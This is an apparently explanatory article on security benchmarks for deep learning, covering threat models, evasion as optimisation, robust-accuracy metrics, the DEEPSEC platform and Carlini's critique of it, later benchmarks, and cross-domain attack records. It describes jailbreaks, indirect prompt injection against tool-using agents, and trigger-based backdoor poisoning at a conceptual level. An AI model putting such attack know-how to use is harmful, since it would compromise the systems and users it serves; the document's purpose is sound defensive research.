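# Shared security benchmarks for deep learning: attack libraries, robustness scores and the cost of testing

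## What it means to test a model's security

In deep learning, a network of many layers learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Such networks recognise images, transcribe speech, detect malicious programs and, as large language models, produce text. They also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. For example, an attacker can make a network name the wrong object in a photograph by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

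A security benchmark measures how well a model withstands attack, and researchers have wanted a shared one for most of a decade. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) complained in *Adversarial Examples*, an early survey, that most papers on attacks and defences came without public code, and that some researchers had reached different conclusions only because their experimental settings differed. They asked for a platform on which attackers and defenders would use the same dataset, classifier and assumptions about the attacker. The problem remained eight years later, when Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that results from different papers routinely can't be compared for lack of reliable benchmarks.

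Testing security is hard partly because it differs in kind from testing accuracy. To measure accuracy, a tester draws a few thousand inputs of the sort the model will meet and counts the correct answers. The share correct is a fair estimate of later performance when nobody picks inputs to cause trouble, but an attacker does exactly that. If a system fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users may never come across that input, and a tester probably won't either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the chance of seeing such a failure in a million random trials at just under 0.1%. An attacker who can search for the input has far better odds and needs to find it only once.

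Security testers therefore look for the worst input an attacker could produce. They can seldom compute it exactly, because each input can be altered in an enormous number of ways, and methods that prove a result for all of them do not yet scale to large networks. Instead, they search for it by running attacks, which can miss it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats any test with a fixed attack as a stand-in for the true worst case, useful only to the extent that the attack would find the failures that exist. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. For this reason, researchers also build adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test.

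### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Three goals come from general computer security: disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity by making it give wrong outputs, and compromising privacy. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

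An evasion attack changes an input while the model is in use so that the model makes a mistake. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers demonstrated evasion against simple spam filters in 2004 and against deep image classifiers in 2013. Later attacks used physical objects, including stickers on road signs and printed glasses frames that misled face recognition.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls part of the training data, or the model's parameters, and uses this to degrade the whole model or to change its answers on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a response that poisoning plants in the model and that a trigger in the input sets off. In the first such attack, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the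 researchers had chosen. A test on ordinary images can easily miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, which reveals a person's diagnosis if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the records. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to infer its architecture or parameters, often to prepare for a stronger attack. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make the model compute for longer and consume more power, which slows the service for other users.

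Two more types of attack target language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection works because applications combine their own instructions with untrusted text, and the model has no dependable way to tell the two apart. In the indirect form, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the victim is often the person using the system. These attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent with tools to run code or send messages.

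What a tester needs depends on the attack. An evasion test requires a finished model and some labelled inputs. A poisoning test requires some control over the training, and a membership test requires knowing which records the developer trained on. If a company gives outsiders only a query interface, they cannot run many of these tests.

### Threat models

A robustness score means little without a threat model, which describes what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues, who define the threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, consider it part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could refute the claim by replacing the picture with another one or rewriting the network's weights.

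Attacks differ in which errors they aim to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. For a malware detector, the only error that usually matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, parameters and any defence. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the replies, which may contain confidence scores or only the final label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, for example. Restricting attackers to black-box access offers limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.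 An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them to the target.

To decide which attacker a benchmark should assume, Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They allow a defence to keep a secret that the defender can easily replace and an attacker cannot extract through queries. They add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, saying that a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

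Real attackers often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. A white-box score is therefore better read as a bound on what a capable attacker could do than as a forecast of what a typical attacker will do. Someone who runs a phishing filter may reasonably want both the bound and the forecast.

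Threat models are most often vague about how much time and how many queries an attacker can use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence does not increase robustness by lengthening the time needed to make an adversarial example from one second to ten. That seems right for an attacker with a computer and plenty of time, but less obviously right when the target accepts only a limited number of queries. In that case, the threat model should include the limit.

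### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Evasion has the most developed mathematics of all these attacks, and much of the vocabulary of benchmarking comes from it. Let x be an input, for instance an image written as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The model f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function L measures how wrong the prediction is. The attacker looks for a change δ, the perturbation, that solves this problem:

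maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The attacker tries to make the model as wrong as possible while keeping the change within the perturbation budget ε and the result a valid image. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the pixel values raises the loss fastest. The attack repeatedly steps in that direction and brings the image back within the budget whenever the total change exceeds ε.

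The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for an ℓp norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Four are in common use, and they can give different sizes for the same change. Suppose an image has three values, and an attacker raises the first by 3 brightness steps, lowers the second by 4, and leaves the third unchanged.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many values changed | 2 |
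| ℓ1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 7 |
| ℓ2 | The straight-line distance between the two images | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any single value | 4 |

A limit on ℓ∞ allows a faint change everywhere in the image, while a limit on ℓ0 allows a drastic change in a few places. With 255 steps between black and full brightness, a common ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A budget has meaning only together with its norm. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold that if a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that stays within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 but exceeds the ℓ2 limit does not break the defence, though it may be informative.

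The problem has a second form, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes an error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Minimum-norm attacks yield more information per run, because an image counts as broken at every budget equal to or larger than its smallest successful change. One set of results therefore gives the model's score at any ε.

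Small ℓp changes are only a small part of what attackers do. Malware authors, for example, don't care whether a modified program looks similar as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat model is highly limited, but they defend it because its precision makes progress measurable and because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

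### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change up to ε. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images before any attack, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Under attack at budget ε, it still classifies 50 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack caused errors on 40 of the 90 images the model had classified correctly, so the ASR is 40/90, or about 44%. Cinà and colleagues instead count every image that ends up misclassified, including the 10 that were wrong from the start, and divide by all 100, which gives an ASR of 50%. Both formulas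 are valid, but readers cannot tell which one was used unless the report states its counting rule. Counting is even harder with language models.

Under the first definition, ASR equals one minus the ratio of robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy, so ASR alone can make a bad model look better than it is. A classifier that gets 45 of the 100 images right, and still gets 25 right under attack, has the same ASR of 44% but half the robust accuracy.

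The documentation of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, includes a small test in which a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. A standard gradient attack at ε = 8/255 reduced the model's accuracy to 58%. A stronger attack on the same model, at the same ε, reduced it to 54%, or 27 images. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack could lower it.

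Even the true figure would be an average, since it takes the worst change for each image and then averages over images. Jung and Szyller point out that a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show how the model handles the inputs that are easiest to attack. To create such inputs, they picked training images close to the boundary between two classes, gave them the wrong label and trained the model on them. They then searched for small changes that would restore the original label. With one common defence, and 1% of the training images relabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82% on ordinary images. This shows that an average can hide much greater weakness on some inputs, though the 91% doesn't estimate everyday risk because the planted images are an extreme case by design.

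### Libraries, benchmarks, leaderboards and platforms

An attack library is a collection of attack implementations with a common interface. CleverHans and Foolbox are early examples. The library supplies the attacks, while the user chooses the model, data and budget and interprets the result.

A benchmark fixes those choices so that results are comparable. It specifies the test inputs, the threat model and the scoring rule, and it may use a library for the attacks, as the 58% run in the RobustBench documentation used Foolbox. A benchmark can also test attacks instead of models. Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench compares 102 attacks on a fixed set of models.

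A leaderboard is a published ranking of benchmark results. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the top entry has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A benchmark can exist without a leaderboard, and adding one creates further problems because developers start to work towards the ranking.

A platform is the software that takes in a model, selects and runs attacks on it, and records and reports the results. Workshop slides from NIST (2026) describe the institute's Dioptra as a "software test platform" for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. A platform can host many benchmarks or none. Without a benchmark, users have no common basis for comparing their results.

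Proposals for a cross-domain platform call for one system that covers several data types and attack types. Attack categories seem easier to share across data types than the tests themselves. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy of attacks on predictive models holds regardless of data type, and they list attacks on images, text, audio, video, tabular records and security data such as network traffic. But methods built for images, where any small change yields another valid image, produce impossible inputs when researchers apply them unchanged to network traffic. Robust accuracy at budget ε also has no direct meaning for membership inference or model extraction. If a model takes in images and text together, attackers can alter both at once, and a platform that tested each data type separately would miss these combined attacks.

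## Platforms proposed since 2017, and why DEEPSEC's results failed

In 2017, Yuan and colleagues called for a platform resembling an ongoing contest, in which attackers and defenders would both submit entries to a common benchmark. They drew the workflow but did not build it. Their survey considers only evasion attacks. It covers applications from malware detection to face recognition, but deals mainly with image classifiers, the target of most attacks at the time.

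Yuan and colleagues also separate one-time attacks, which compute a change in a single step, from iterative attacks, which refine it over many steps. Iterative attacks usually produce better adversarial examples but need more queries and computing time. A platform that relies heavily on one-time attacks therefore tends to make models look more robust than they are.

### How DEEPSEC worked

Two years later, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, described what they called the first working system of this kind. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. According to the project page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, the software has five modules. One contains 16 attacks, half of them targeted and half untargeted, and another contains 13 defences. The third applies ten metrics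 to the attacks to measure how well the adversarial examples meet an attacker's practical needs. The fourth applies five metrics to the defences to measure how well a defended model keeps the abilities of the original. The fifth tests the defences against the attacks.

The workflow has four steps. First, the user trains ordinary models on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and picks some clean images at random. Next, the attacks produce adversarial examples against these models, and the platform stores these examples. The user then applies the defences to obtain defended models. Finally, the platform feeds the stored examples to the defended models and records how many they classify correctly.

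This order saves a lot of computing. With 16 attacks and 13 defences, running each attack afresh on each defended model would take up to 208 runs per dataset instead of 16.

Ling and colleagues concluded from the results that all state-of-the-art defences are "more or less effective against existing attacks", and that all methods for detecting adversarial examples performed about equally well. They also reported that larger changes to an input were not necessarily easier to detect.

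Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and the first author of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, began posting objections on the project's GitHub page before the conference. Carlini (2019) collected them in a short paper, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, and presented the critique as a poster at the conference that had accepted DEEPSEC.

### Replaying attacks on defended models

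The most serious objection is that DEEPSEC makes its adversarial examples on undefended models before testing the defenses, so no attack has access to a defended model. The results show only whether examples made for one model also fool another. Carlini calls this a "non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query, and transfer-only" test and compares it to judging one cipher by the exact technique that breaks a different cipher.

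Carlini (2019) gives another comparison in the GitHub thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. If an engineer designed a processor that stored the bytes of each number in a new order, existing malware would fail on it. But the processor would be no more secure, because the change would only have broken programs written for other machines.

The owner of the DEEPSEC repository replied in the same thread, pointing out that the paper specifies "non-adaptive and white-box" attackers near the start. These attackers know the target model fully but are unaware of any defence. The owner also argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on its designer's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove a particular adaptive attack is the best one. In most cases, users could attack a defended model directly by loading its file in place of the original model's.

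Skill is a fair concern, because a benchmark should make results comparable, and two teams that design their own attacks against the same defence may well get different scores. But this doesn't justify DEEPSEC's procedure, because Ling and colleagues could have run the same 16 attacks, unmodified, on each defended model. Carlini maintains that even a non-adaptive white-box test requires at least this much. It would have taken more computing but no special skill, and if the owner was right about loading other model files, the code could already do most of it. The scores would then have come from attacks on the defences themselves, although they would still have been too high for some, since many of the defences in DEEPSEC mask gradients or contain steps that have no gradient.

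Carlini replied in March 2019, setting aside the question of what a security evaluation should be and focusing on how the paper presented its findings. Carlini argued that a restriction stated in the second section belonged in the abstract, the introduction, the conclusion and every general claim. For example, the claim that most defences can withstand some attacks should have been limited to "transfer-only attacks". Carlini added that a speaker at NDSS, another security conference, had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attackers.

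Carlini seems clearly right on this narrower point. Carlini also accepts that the experiment provides useful information about transfer between models, so the figures still have some value. However, "more or less effective" was wrong as a statement about security. According to the critique, most of the defences in DEEPSEC offer 0% robustness against the best attacks known at the time.

### Errors in the implementations

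Some of the attacks were also weaker than they should have been. The simplest example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Ling and colleagues reported that FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Carlini reimplemented the attack, ran it on their model and found that it succeeded 66% of the time.

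A difference like this could come from the model rather than the attack. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini describes checking this by copying the DEEPSEC model's weights into a second software framework, where the established CleverHans library could attack the copy. The copy and the original gave the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. FGSM from CleverHans succeeded against the copy 61% of the time, and the resulting images fooled the original DEEPSEC model at the same rate. The fault therefore lay in DEEPSEC's version of the attack, though Carlini could not yet say what it was.

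Other attacks also succeeded less often in DEEPSEC than elsewhere. JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels, succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% of the time in the official CleverHans version. Two iterative gradient attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), succeeded 75.6% and 82.4% of the time, while earlier work had reported 100%.

Carlini also found mistakes in DEEPSEC's version of a defence called PGD adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly makes adversarial examples with the PGD attack and trains the model to classify them correctly. The original method trains only on those examples, but DEEPSEC mixed in clean images. It also used a smaller network than the original and trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini suggests that these differences may explain why DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial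 training above the PGD version, contrary to earlier studies. Because an error in an attack makes every defence look better, while an error in a defence makes only that defence look worse, a platform with both kinds of error can rank defences wrongly as well as score them wrongly.

Carlini examined four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. The 24 of DEEPSEC's 29 implementations he did not examine may have been correct, but the flaws in the other five were a bad sign, and he advised against using the platform until someone had confirmed that the rest were correct. CleverHans already had correct open-source versions of all five, and a comparison with them would have exposed the problems.

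### Missing error bars

DEEPSEC didn't report how much its results varied from run to run. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that mean. The 66% from the reimplementation is almost five standard deviations above it, so chance can't account for the difference.

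If two attacks' scores each have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a gap of less than about 19 points could easily be noise. Other attacks may vary less than FGSM, but readers could not tell without error bars. Carlini concludes that many of the pairwise comparisons would not be statistically significant.

### Averages over attacks and threat models

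DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. Carlini (2019) objects to this in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*, arguing that a worst-case mindset is perhaps the main thing that separates security from other kinds of robustness. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under a tenth, while another keeps 60% under all ten. The first has the higher average, 81% against 60%, but it gives no protection from anyone who uses the tenth attack.

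Similarly, in its CIFAR-10 results, the DEEPSEC paper highlighted NAT, a basic form of adversarial training, because it had the highest average security. But when researchers attacked the defences directly, NAT was less accurate than PGD adversarial training under every measure of distortion.

The averages also mixed threat models with different norms. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% under DEEPSEC's method would mean that a randomly chosen attack fails 60% of the time. The attacker first picks a threat model, with a 50% chance of ℓ∞, 45% of ℓ2 and 5% of ℓ0, and then picks at random one of the attacks DEEPSEC included for that threat model. No real attacker would behave like this. The weights also depend on which attacks the platform contains, so adding another ℓ2 attack would change the score of an unchanged defence.

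DEEPSEC's comparison of detectors, which try to flag adversarial inputs, had a related fault. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Carlini notes in the draft that Ling and colleagues adjusted the thresholds separately for each attack. In practice, defenders must choose a threshold before they know which attack is coming. The adjustment was meant to equalise the false alarm rates, but they still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. A detector can catch more attacks simply because it raises six times as many false alarms, so the average detection rates are very hard to interpret.

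### Comparing attacks on different images

DEEPSEC reported that the LLC attack succeeded 39% of the time against PGD adversarial training and its successor, ILLC, only 16.3%, even though ILLC is a much stronger attack. LLC pushes an image in one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC does the same over many steps.

The percentages had different denominators because DEEPSEC tested a defended model only on the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended one. LLC had fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, and ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000. The 39% is about 52 images, and the 16.3% is 163. DEEPSEC never tested the remaining 866 LLC images on the defended model, so nobody knows how many would have fooled it.

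This way of counting can inflate a weak attack's score. It excludes the difficult images, on which the attack fails at the first stage, and the few that remain may be unusually easy to misclassify. Counting over the same 1,000 images for every attack would have avoided the problem.

### Budgets and threat models

Some of DEEPSEC's perturbation budgets were too large to test anything useful. A budget is meant to limit changes to an image so that its correct label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255, and in some tests up to 0.5 or 0.6. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey. At 0.6, every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6, enough to show a faint version of a completely different picture. If a model changes its prediction on such an image, it has not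 necessarily made a mistake.

Ling and colleagues should have seen from one DEEPSEC result that something was wrong. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than an attacker with a budget of 0.2. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best attack can never get worse as the budget grows. The draft of the critique attributes the anomaly to a limitation of the attack DEEPSEC used, FGSM, which takes a single step that grows with the budget and can be less effective than a shorter step.

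DEEPSEC also tested defences against changes that their inventors had never claimed the defences could withstand. PGD adversarial training, for instance, was claimed to be robust on CIFAR-10 only to ℓ∞ changes below 0.031, but DEEPSEC included attacks that use other norms. Carlini does not rule out such tests, but says that researchers should state explicitly when they go beyond a defence's original threat model. Similarly, DEEPSEC graded each attack on all kinds of distortion, although each attack minimises only a particular kind.

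Ling and colleagues do not appear to have revised the platform much after this. According to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the *DEEPSEC* code last changed on 21 May 2019 and has 15 open issues.

### Dong and colleagues' benchmark

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) later built a new platform, described in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, that avoided several of these faults. They cite Carlini's critique and ran their white-box attacks directly on the defended models. They substituted an approximate gradient when a defence had no usable one, and averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defence added randomness.

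They tested 16 image classifiers, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Two of the 16 had no defence. The benchmark has 15 attacks, counting three methods twice because they appear as both white-box and transfer attacks. Four other attacks query the model and use its confidence scores, and two use only the final label. The tests covered targeted and untargeted attacks under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Like Ling and colleagues, they tested some defences beyond their intended threat models, but they said so and listed each defence's intended threat model.

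Their figures also show how misleading a transfer-only test can be. The table gives the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BIM appears twice, once with direct access to the model and once with examples transferred from a substitute model. The last column is for NATTACK, which uses only the model's confidence scores.

| Model | No attack | BIM, white-box | BIM, transferred | NATTACK |
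|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES (another form of adversarial training) | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 55.8% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| ADP (several networks voting) | 94.1% | 12.2% | 71.4% | 2.4% |

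Judged on transferred examples alone, an undefended network looks as robust as one with PGD adversarial training. With direct access, the attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but the PGD-trained network's only to 48.3%. The comparison with DEEPSEC isn't exact, because Dong and colleagues made the transferred examples on adversarially trained networks and DEEPSEC used undefended ones. Still, a ranking based on transfer would have put ADP near the top, although NATTACK reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

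The table also shows why a benchmark needs more than one good attack. NATTACK, a black-box attack, did more damage than white-box BIM to both JPEG compression and ADP. A white-box attacker could also use NATTACK, so BIM's figures overstated the robustness of these two defences. Against RSE, white-box BIM reduced accuracy to 23.5%, while the black-box attack NES left it at 79.7%, because RSE's random noise disrupts attacks that estimate the gradient from queries. A benchmark that used only NES would have rated RSE above every form of adversarial training in the test.

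Dong and colleagues recommend two curves instead of a single score. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks give this curve directly. For fixed-budget attacks, the paper uses a binary search on each image to find the smallest budget that succeeds. The curves for two defenses can cross. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than PGD adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so a test at one budget could not have settled which was better.

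The second curve plots accuracy against attack strength, measured in iterations or queries. Dong and colleagues consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after ten, even though both have the same worst-case accuracy. This difference matters mostly when the number of queries is limited, as with the defences that merely slow an attacker down.

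Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings against every defence and left the effect of those settings to later work. This makes the comparison uniform, but a more careful attacker would tune the settings to each target. Their main finding was that adversarial training produced the most robust of the models they tested, and that it also protected against some threat models the developers had not trained for. They warn that new results may overturn their findings.

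### Guo and colleagues' 23 metrics

Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* that accuracy and attack success rate measure only a model's outputs and so reveal little about why a defence is weak. They think RobustBench has this limitation. Their platform calculates 23 metrics, several of them from DEEPSEC.

Some of the metrics describe the test data. Neuron coverage, for example, measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a network. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides the range between them into 100 equal sections and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. If a network had 1,000 neurons and the inputs reached 60,000 of the 100,000 sections, coverage would be 60%. Two related metrics count the neurons that the inputs push outside that range. Other metrics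 estimate how visible a change is to people, for instance by giving more weight to changes in smooth areas of the image, where they are easier to see.

The remaining metrics measure properties of the model, including its accuracy with and without attacks, its confidence in wrong answers and the sensitivity of individual neurons. Guo and colleagues also measure errors on images with ordinary corruptions such as snow and blur. They report that some defences with high accuracy under attack did poorly on the more detailed metrics, and they recommend testing with other attacks as well as ℓ∞ ones.

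These metrics may help a developer find a model's weaknesses, but they do not replace a strong attack. A set of inputs can reach most of a network's neurons and still miss the one change that an attacker would use. Several of the metrics, including DEEPSEC's average size of the change, also average over successful adversarial examples only, which repeats the problem of the 134 images. A weak attack that succeeds only on the easiest images may appear to need smaller changes than a strong attack that succeeds on nearly all of them.

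Metric names can also mislead. Guo and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy on white-box attacks" as the share of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, but "adversarial accuracy on black-box attacks" as the share that it gets right. A high figure is therefore bad on the first metric and good on the second, and averaging the two would give a meaningless number.

### From images to other domains

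DEEPSEC, Dong and colleagues' benchmark and Guo and colleagues' framework all describe their subject as deep learning models or deep neural networks in general, but they tested only image classifiers. DEEPSEC used digits and small photographs. Dong and colleagues replaced the digits with ImageNet, and Guo and colleagues added SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All the attacks in the three were evasion attacks. Guo and colleagues also tested snow and blur, which are not attacks because nobody chooses them to cause an error. They say that users can add their own algorithms to the platform and test models written in any programming language, but they report results only for images.

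Developers have continued to propose platforms, including Canary in 2023, AI-Compass in 2024 and Auto-ART in April 2026. Auto-ART covers more than 50 attacks, from evasion to attacks on AI agents, so there is far more code to check than Ling and colleagues had with 16 attacks.

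## Describing attackers so that different domains can share a benchmark

For image classifiers, the perturbation budget ε and its norm define much of the threat model because they set what an attacker may change and by how much. A small budget also ensures that the picture still shows the same thing. A malware file or a prompt has no comparable number, and an attacker who copies a model may not alter any input at all. A benchmark that covers several domains therefore needs a fuller record of each attack, with the same fields for every domain.

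### The attack record

Six fields cover most of what a tester has to know. The goal is the error, leak or drain on resources the attacker wants to cause. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and its defences, while access is what the attacker can do, such as send queries or contribute training data. The permitted changes are the parts of an input the attacker may alter. The budget limits the size of those changes and the queries and computing time used to find them. The validity test determines whether the altered input would still serve the attacker's purpose.

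| Field | Image | Malware file | Text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label, or one chosen label | A "harmless" verdict on a malicious file | A reply that the model is meant to refuse |
| Knowledge | Architecture, parameters, training data, defences | The same, plus the features the detector measures | The same, plus hidden instructions and filters |
| Access | A copy of the model, or queries that return scores or labels | A copy of the detector, or queries that return a verdict | A copy of the model, or queries that return text |
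| Permitted changes | Pixel values | Contents of the file | Wording, order and added text |
| Budget | ε under a stated norm; queries; computing time | Bytes changed or added; queries; computing time | Words or tokens changed; queries; computing time |
| Validity test | The picture still shows the same thing | The file still runs and still does harm | The text still makes the same request |

An attacker's goal, knowledge and access can be described in nearly the same words across domains, as can limits on queries and computing time. Each domain needs its own rules for which changes to an input are permitted, how large they can be and how to test that the changed input is still valid. A pixel change of 8/255, 2,000 extra bytes and five replaced words can't be measured on a common scale. A shared benchmark can therefore compare two malware detectors under the same attack limits, but it can't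 show that a malware detector is more robust than an image classifier.

Even the fields that carry over between domains need careful wording. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) describes a platform for testing detectors of malware, malicious network traffic and spam, and distinguishes four levels of attacker knowledge. A transparent-box attacker knows the model and its defences, while a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but not the defences. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as which features the detector extracts, and can query it. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and has to build a substitute model.

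Other researchers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Under the usual definition, a white-box attacker also knows the defences, and a black-box attacker may send queries. The owner of the DEEPSEC repository used "white-box" much as Zhang and colleagues do, which misled at least one conference speaker. A record that lists each thing the attacker knows avoids this confusion.

If the attacker builds an attack on one system and uses it on another, the record should also name the first system. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts such transfers into six kinds, depending on whether the attack moves to a new input, dataset, type of data, model, task or piece of hardware. It uses "cross-domain" for a move between datasets, such as from general photographs to pictures of flowers, and "cross-modality" for a move from images to video. A claim that an attack works "across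 domains" can therefore mean only that it works on more than one dataset of images.

### Valid images, files and texts

An image changed within a small ℓp budget needs no separate validity test. If no pixel value changes by more than 8 of 255 steps, a person will almost always see the same object. This is no longer assured at larger budgets, such as the 0.5 used in some DEEPSEC tests.

Changing even one byte of a malware file can stop it from running, which makes it harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a modified file to remain both executable and malicious. They note that general platforms such as CleverHans, Foolbox and DEEPSEC don't incorporate this kind of security-domain knowledge, so testers can't apply them directly.

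Attackers are hard to describe in a shared benchmark partly because many security detectors work from a list of measurements, such as the number of packets in a connection and their average size, rather than from the file or traffic itself. An attack can change these numbers directly, but the new numbers may not match any real file or traffic. For example, a connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If an attack lowers the average to 300 and leaves the other two numbers alone, no real connection could have all three values.

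Zhang and colleagues allow two solutions. In a feature-space attack, the tester alters the measurements and then uses a remapping function to turn them back into a possible file or connection. In a problem-space attack, the tester edits the real object directly. Problem-space attacks give stronger evidence because an attacker could actually send the result, but they take more work for each new file format.

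Invalid results should count as failures. If an attack modifies 100 malicious files and 80 get past the detector, but only 30 of those still work, its success rate is 30%. A tester who didn't check whether the files still work would report 80% and might rank a crude attack that breaks most files above a careful one.

Altered text has to keep its meaning, which is harder to check than a program's behavior. A tester can run a program in an isolated environment and watch what it does, but two readers may disagree about whether a paraphrase means the same thing as the original. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because deleting "not" changes one word and reverses a sentence, while a complete rewrite may preserve the meaning. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a second model that scores similarity also makes errors.

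An attacker who rewords a prompt must preserve the request. If the rewording turns a forbidden request into a harmless one, the attack has failed, because a helpful answer is then correct behaviour. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a threat model for jailbreaks may have to specify how likely an attack must be to succeed.

### Backdoors

Attacks on training, privacy or running time need their own measures and different entries in the record. For a backdoor, access means control over some of the training data or the model's parameters, and the budget is usually the share of the data that the attacker poisons. The permitted changes may include the labels, but in a clean-label attack every label stays correct, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot.

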